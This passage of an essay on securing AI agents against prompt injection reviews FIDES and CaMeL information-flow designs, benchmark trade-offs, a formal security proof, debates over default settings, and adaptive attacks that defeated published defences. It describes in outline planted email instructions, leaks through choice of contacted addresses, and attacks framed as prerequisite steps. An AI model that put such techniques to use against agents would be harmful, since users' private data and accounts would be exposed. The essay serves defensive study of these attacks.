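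CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has a model write a small program for each task. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also tracks the origin of data but lets the agent plan as it goes.

FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

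{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who wants a summary of her last three emails sent to a colleague on Slack. FIDES handles it in five steps:

1. The planner, a model that can use tools, receives the request and asks for the three emails.
2. Ordinary code labels the emails untrusted and stores them. The planner receives only a name for the stored text, such as "emails-0".
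3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is stored under that name. The code stores the summary under another name, also labelled untrusted.
4. The planner proposes sending a Slack message to the colleague, with the second name in place of the text.
5. The code checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send. It then puts in the summary and sends the message.

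If an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send anything. It could still write a false or empty summary.

A stricter policy would also check who may read the data. In this example, it would block the message unless the colleague was already allowed to read the emails. A user may want to share them anyway, so the maker has to decide whether a request made without outside influence is enough permission.

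Some plans depend on what the data contains. If the user wants a calendar entry only when somebody has asked for a meeting, the planner needs to know whether anyone has. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, so an attacker controls only a single bit. The attacker might cause an unwanted calendar entry but can't pass a new instruction to the planner.

### What the protection costs

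Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An unprotected agent carried out 152 planted attacks, and an agent with the policy checks on carried out none. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them, and how many tasks have a sequence of steps that can be fixed in advance.

| Setting | Unprotected agent | FIDES with checks | Tasks with steps fixed in advance |
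|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 57.1% |

Averaged equally across the four settings, task completion fell from about 84% to 50%. The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks, is relative to a simpler agent under similar checks, which completed about 42%.

The last column suggests two causes for the loss. In office work and travel, most tasks can be planned in advance, so much of the shortfall comes from the model mishandling the stored names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure to 68%, and newer models would probably do better. In banking, FIDES was already close to the share of tasks that can be planned in advance. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are supposed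 to prevent. *AgentArmor* (2025) makes the same criticism of designs that separate planning from execution. A better model won't remove that limit. The yes-or-no answers might help a little, but the researchers left them out of the benchmark.

CaMeL's drawbacks look smaller in one comparison. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as much text. But in *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and Gordon (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the tasks it completed in the banking setting. Their own design completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

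The figure of zero attacks against FIDES also needs some care, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A real product maker has to guess which fields attackers will target. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the released form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a programmer forgets the label, the opposite of the safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

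Data can leak even when every label is correct. An agent that contacts one website if a medical test is positive and another if it is negative reveals the result without sending any labelled data. ZombieAgent used a similar choice of addresses to spell out stolen text. FIDES does not block this kind of leak, because a rule strict enough to do so would stop the agent from contacting almost anything after reading private data. The planner also treats the user's own message as trusted, so it offers little protection when she pastes in an attacker's text or clicks a link containing a prompt.

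### Drop privileges before the first untrusted word

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege limits what a program can do, but an agent also needs a rule for when its access should shrink. Under the rule from Willison's exchange with Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. This closely resembles Biba's integrity model, an older scheme that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer change anything above it.

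*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves mathematically what such a rule can guarantee. It compares an agent with an imaginary copy that has the same plan and limits, but whose model never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that he couldn't learn from the copy. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email instructing the agent to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing, since an ordinary meeting request would have worked. An email that gets the agent to include a password reset code causes a leak, because no request would have made the copy send it.

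Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, before it reads any untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text. An agent that locks its sending tool only after reading an email can still leak what it remembers from an earlier session, even if it locks the tool before opening a secret file.

He also shows why the wording of an approval matters. Suppose Alice reads her reply to a customer and approves it, and the system records only that she has approved one message. An instruction planted in the customer's email can then use that approval to send out her private data, and the system will block her real reply because the approval is gone. If she approves the exact text, the planted message can't go out. An attacker who can time the replies closely might still learn whether the private data matched the approved text, but few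 attackers would care.

This proof is stronger evidence than any benchmark, because it doesn't depend on which attacks the tester thought of. However, it covers only agents that fix their plan before reading, which ChatGPT's agents and Claude Code generally do not. It also leaves out search engines and other tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them. Because the proof concerns only leaks, an agent could wipe a calendar or refuse every request and still count as secure. An agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't give up its sending tool before reading it, so it needs an approval or some other exception.

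### Who should choose the defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to start with no access and protection to be easy enough that people would routinely use it correctly. In AI products these two aims conflict, because a product that starts with no access keeps asking the user for more.

OpenAI describes part of its approach under the heading "Let users decide". When someone connects an app to ChatGPT, OpenAI explains what data the app may expose and what could go wrong. Organisations can turn features off for their members. In Atlas, an agent working on a sensitive site paused if the user switched to another tab, so she had to keep watching. OpenAI compares this to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

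The best argument for this approach is that only the user knows how much a task matters. A freelancer who saves an hour a day by letting an agent answer routine enquiries may reasonably accept a small risk, but a hospital administrator may not. A single strict setting would make the agent much less useful to the freelancer, as the FIDES results suggest, to prevent an attack that few people are known to have suffered. People who find a product too restrictive may also turn off its protections or switch to a competitor with weaker ones.

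The best argument for making products safe by default is that most users don't know enough to choose safe settings themselves. Training probably won't teach them enough. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive courses significantly reduced clicks on phishing emails, a threat that is much easier to explain than prompt injection. People also get used to warnings quickly, and watching an agent work takes up much of the time it was supposed to save. Unsafe settings can also harm people who didn't choose them, such as the contacts who receive a phishing message from a hijacked account.

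Websites became safer from SQL injection because developers changed their methods, without visitors having to learn anything. In advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that follows a European baseline standard for AI security, David C likewise addresses the people who build and run AI systems. He tells them to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, to log failed actions as early signs of an attack, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

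Safe defaults make more sense than user choice when users can't see the risk or when other people bear it. Few users can judge whether a chat window should load pictures from unknown servers. They are better placed to decide which accounts to connect, since most people can understand that an assistant with access to their mail might misuse it. Even then, a maker could request permission when a task needs the account and let the permission expire afterwards.

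Strict defaults protect only the people who keep them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict setting stops 95% of attacks but 60% of users turn it off, while a milder one stops 80% and only 10% turn it off. Across all users, the strict setting stops 38% of attacks and the milder one 72%. The concern is realistic, since many Claude Code users wrote rules to avoid its permission prompts. It supports choosing defaults that people will keep, but gives little support to leaving protection off from the start.

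### Fix the class, not the instance

A repair can block only the reported attack or every attack of the same kind. Published defences against prompt injection have often blocked only the known attacks while appearing to block the whole kind. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

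The researchers tested the defences with attacks that adapted. A program proposed attacks, scored how close each came to succeeding, kept the best and generated new ones from them. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. One defence, Spotlighting, marks text with special symbols to show the model what to trust, and another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, much as Zenity's researchers did with Comet and Atlas.

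These tests favour the attacker more than real life does, because the researchers assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and that no one was watching for repeated attempts. Still, the results show that a defence tested only against old attacks may stop few others.

Litvak found the same weakness in a rule for spotting phishing. Some of his prompts told models to check whether an email's sender and its links used the same domain, and these prompts caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails in his synthetic test set. When the attacker registered one domain and used it for both, the number caught fell by up to half. In 98% of the detailed answers he examined from successful attacks, the model had followed the instruction and reached the wrong conclusion.

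A model that resists most single attempts can still fail when attacks are repeated. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some attacks kept failing while others eventually worked when repeated. Newer models have done much better, including in Anthropic's July test.

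Blocking one route by which data can leave a product is more useful than blocking one wording of an attack. David C points out that an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways, whereas a finished product has a limited number of exits, which its maker could in principle close. In practice, products keep gaining features, and Microsoft's repeated Copilot fixes suggest that new exits can be added or discovered about as fast as engineers close them. A rule that the product never contacts an address the model has written would close many exits at once. Comet's block on local files works in a similar way, and neither rule depends on recognising an attack.

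It's less clear how well such rules hold up against attackers who study them. Narisetty and colleagues found that researchers had tested most designs of this kind only on fixed attacks. They ran a small trial of one such design, Progent, which checks each of the agent's actions against written rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower figure probably means the new attack was weak. The trial used one small model and one attack template, so the results are encouraging but inconclusive.

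### Where the comparison breaks down

Singh and colleagues observe that surveys of older web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. An engineer who replaces a faulty query with a parameterised one can rely on the fix because the database treats the same input the same way every time. A model may respond differently from one attempt to the next. When the attacker asked TicketOracle's chatbot to open the administration page that returned no reply, Qwen and DeepSeek each complied seven times out of ten, so a tester who tried once and got a refusal would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

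Model behaviour also changes when the maker updates the model, even if the rest of the product stays the same. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on the instructions. Adding the same permission to override a rule raised one model's false alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points and another's by 65. Narrow instructions made some capable models worse, by up to 19 points. A maker who has tuned its instructions for one model therefore needs to repeat its security tests when it switches to another, even if the new model is better in general.

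The most important difference is that restricting an agent reduces the range of tasks it can do. Moving to parameterised queries took programmers some work, but visitors to the website lost nothing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so they recommend building agents with limited jobs. A customer-service agent might only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never receive the results. If an agent sorts files for invoices, a separate model can judge each file on its own, so a malicious file can affect only whether it is itself counted as an invoice. David C's recruiting tool could work the same way, so that an applicant might still inflate his own score but couldn't change anyone else's.

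Some everyday requests need very little access. If a tenant asks what her landlord decided about the lease, the assistant only needs to read her mail and show her an answer, so it could be blocked from sending data anywhere else before it opens the first message. If she asks it to pay whatever the landlord's latest email demands, the amount and the account have to come from the email. Because that email could be forged, the assistant should show her both and wait for her to approve that exact payment.
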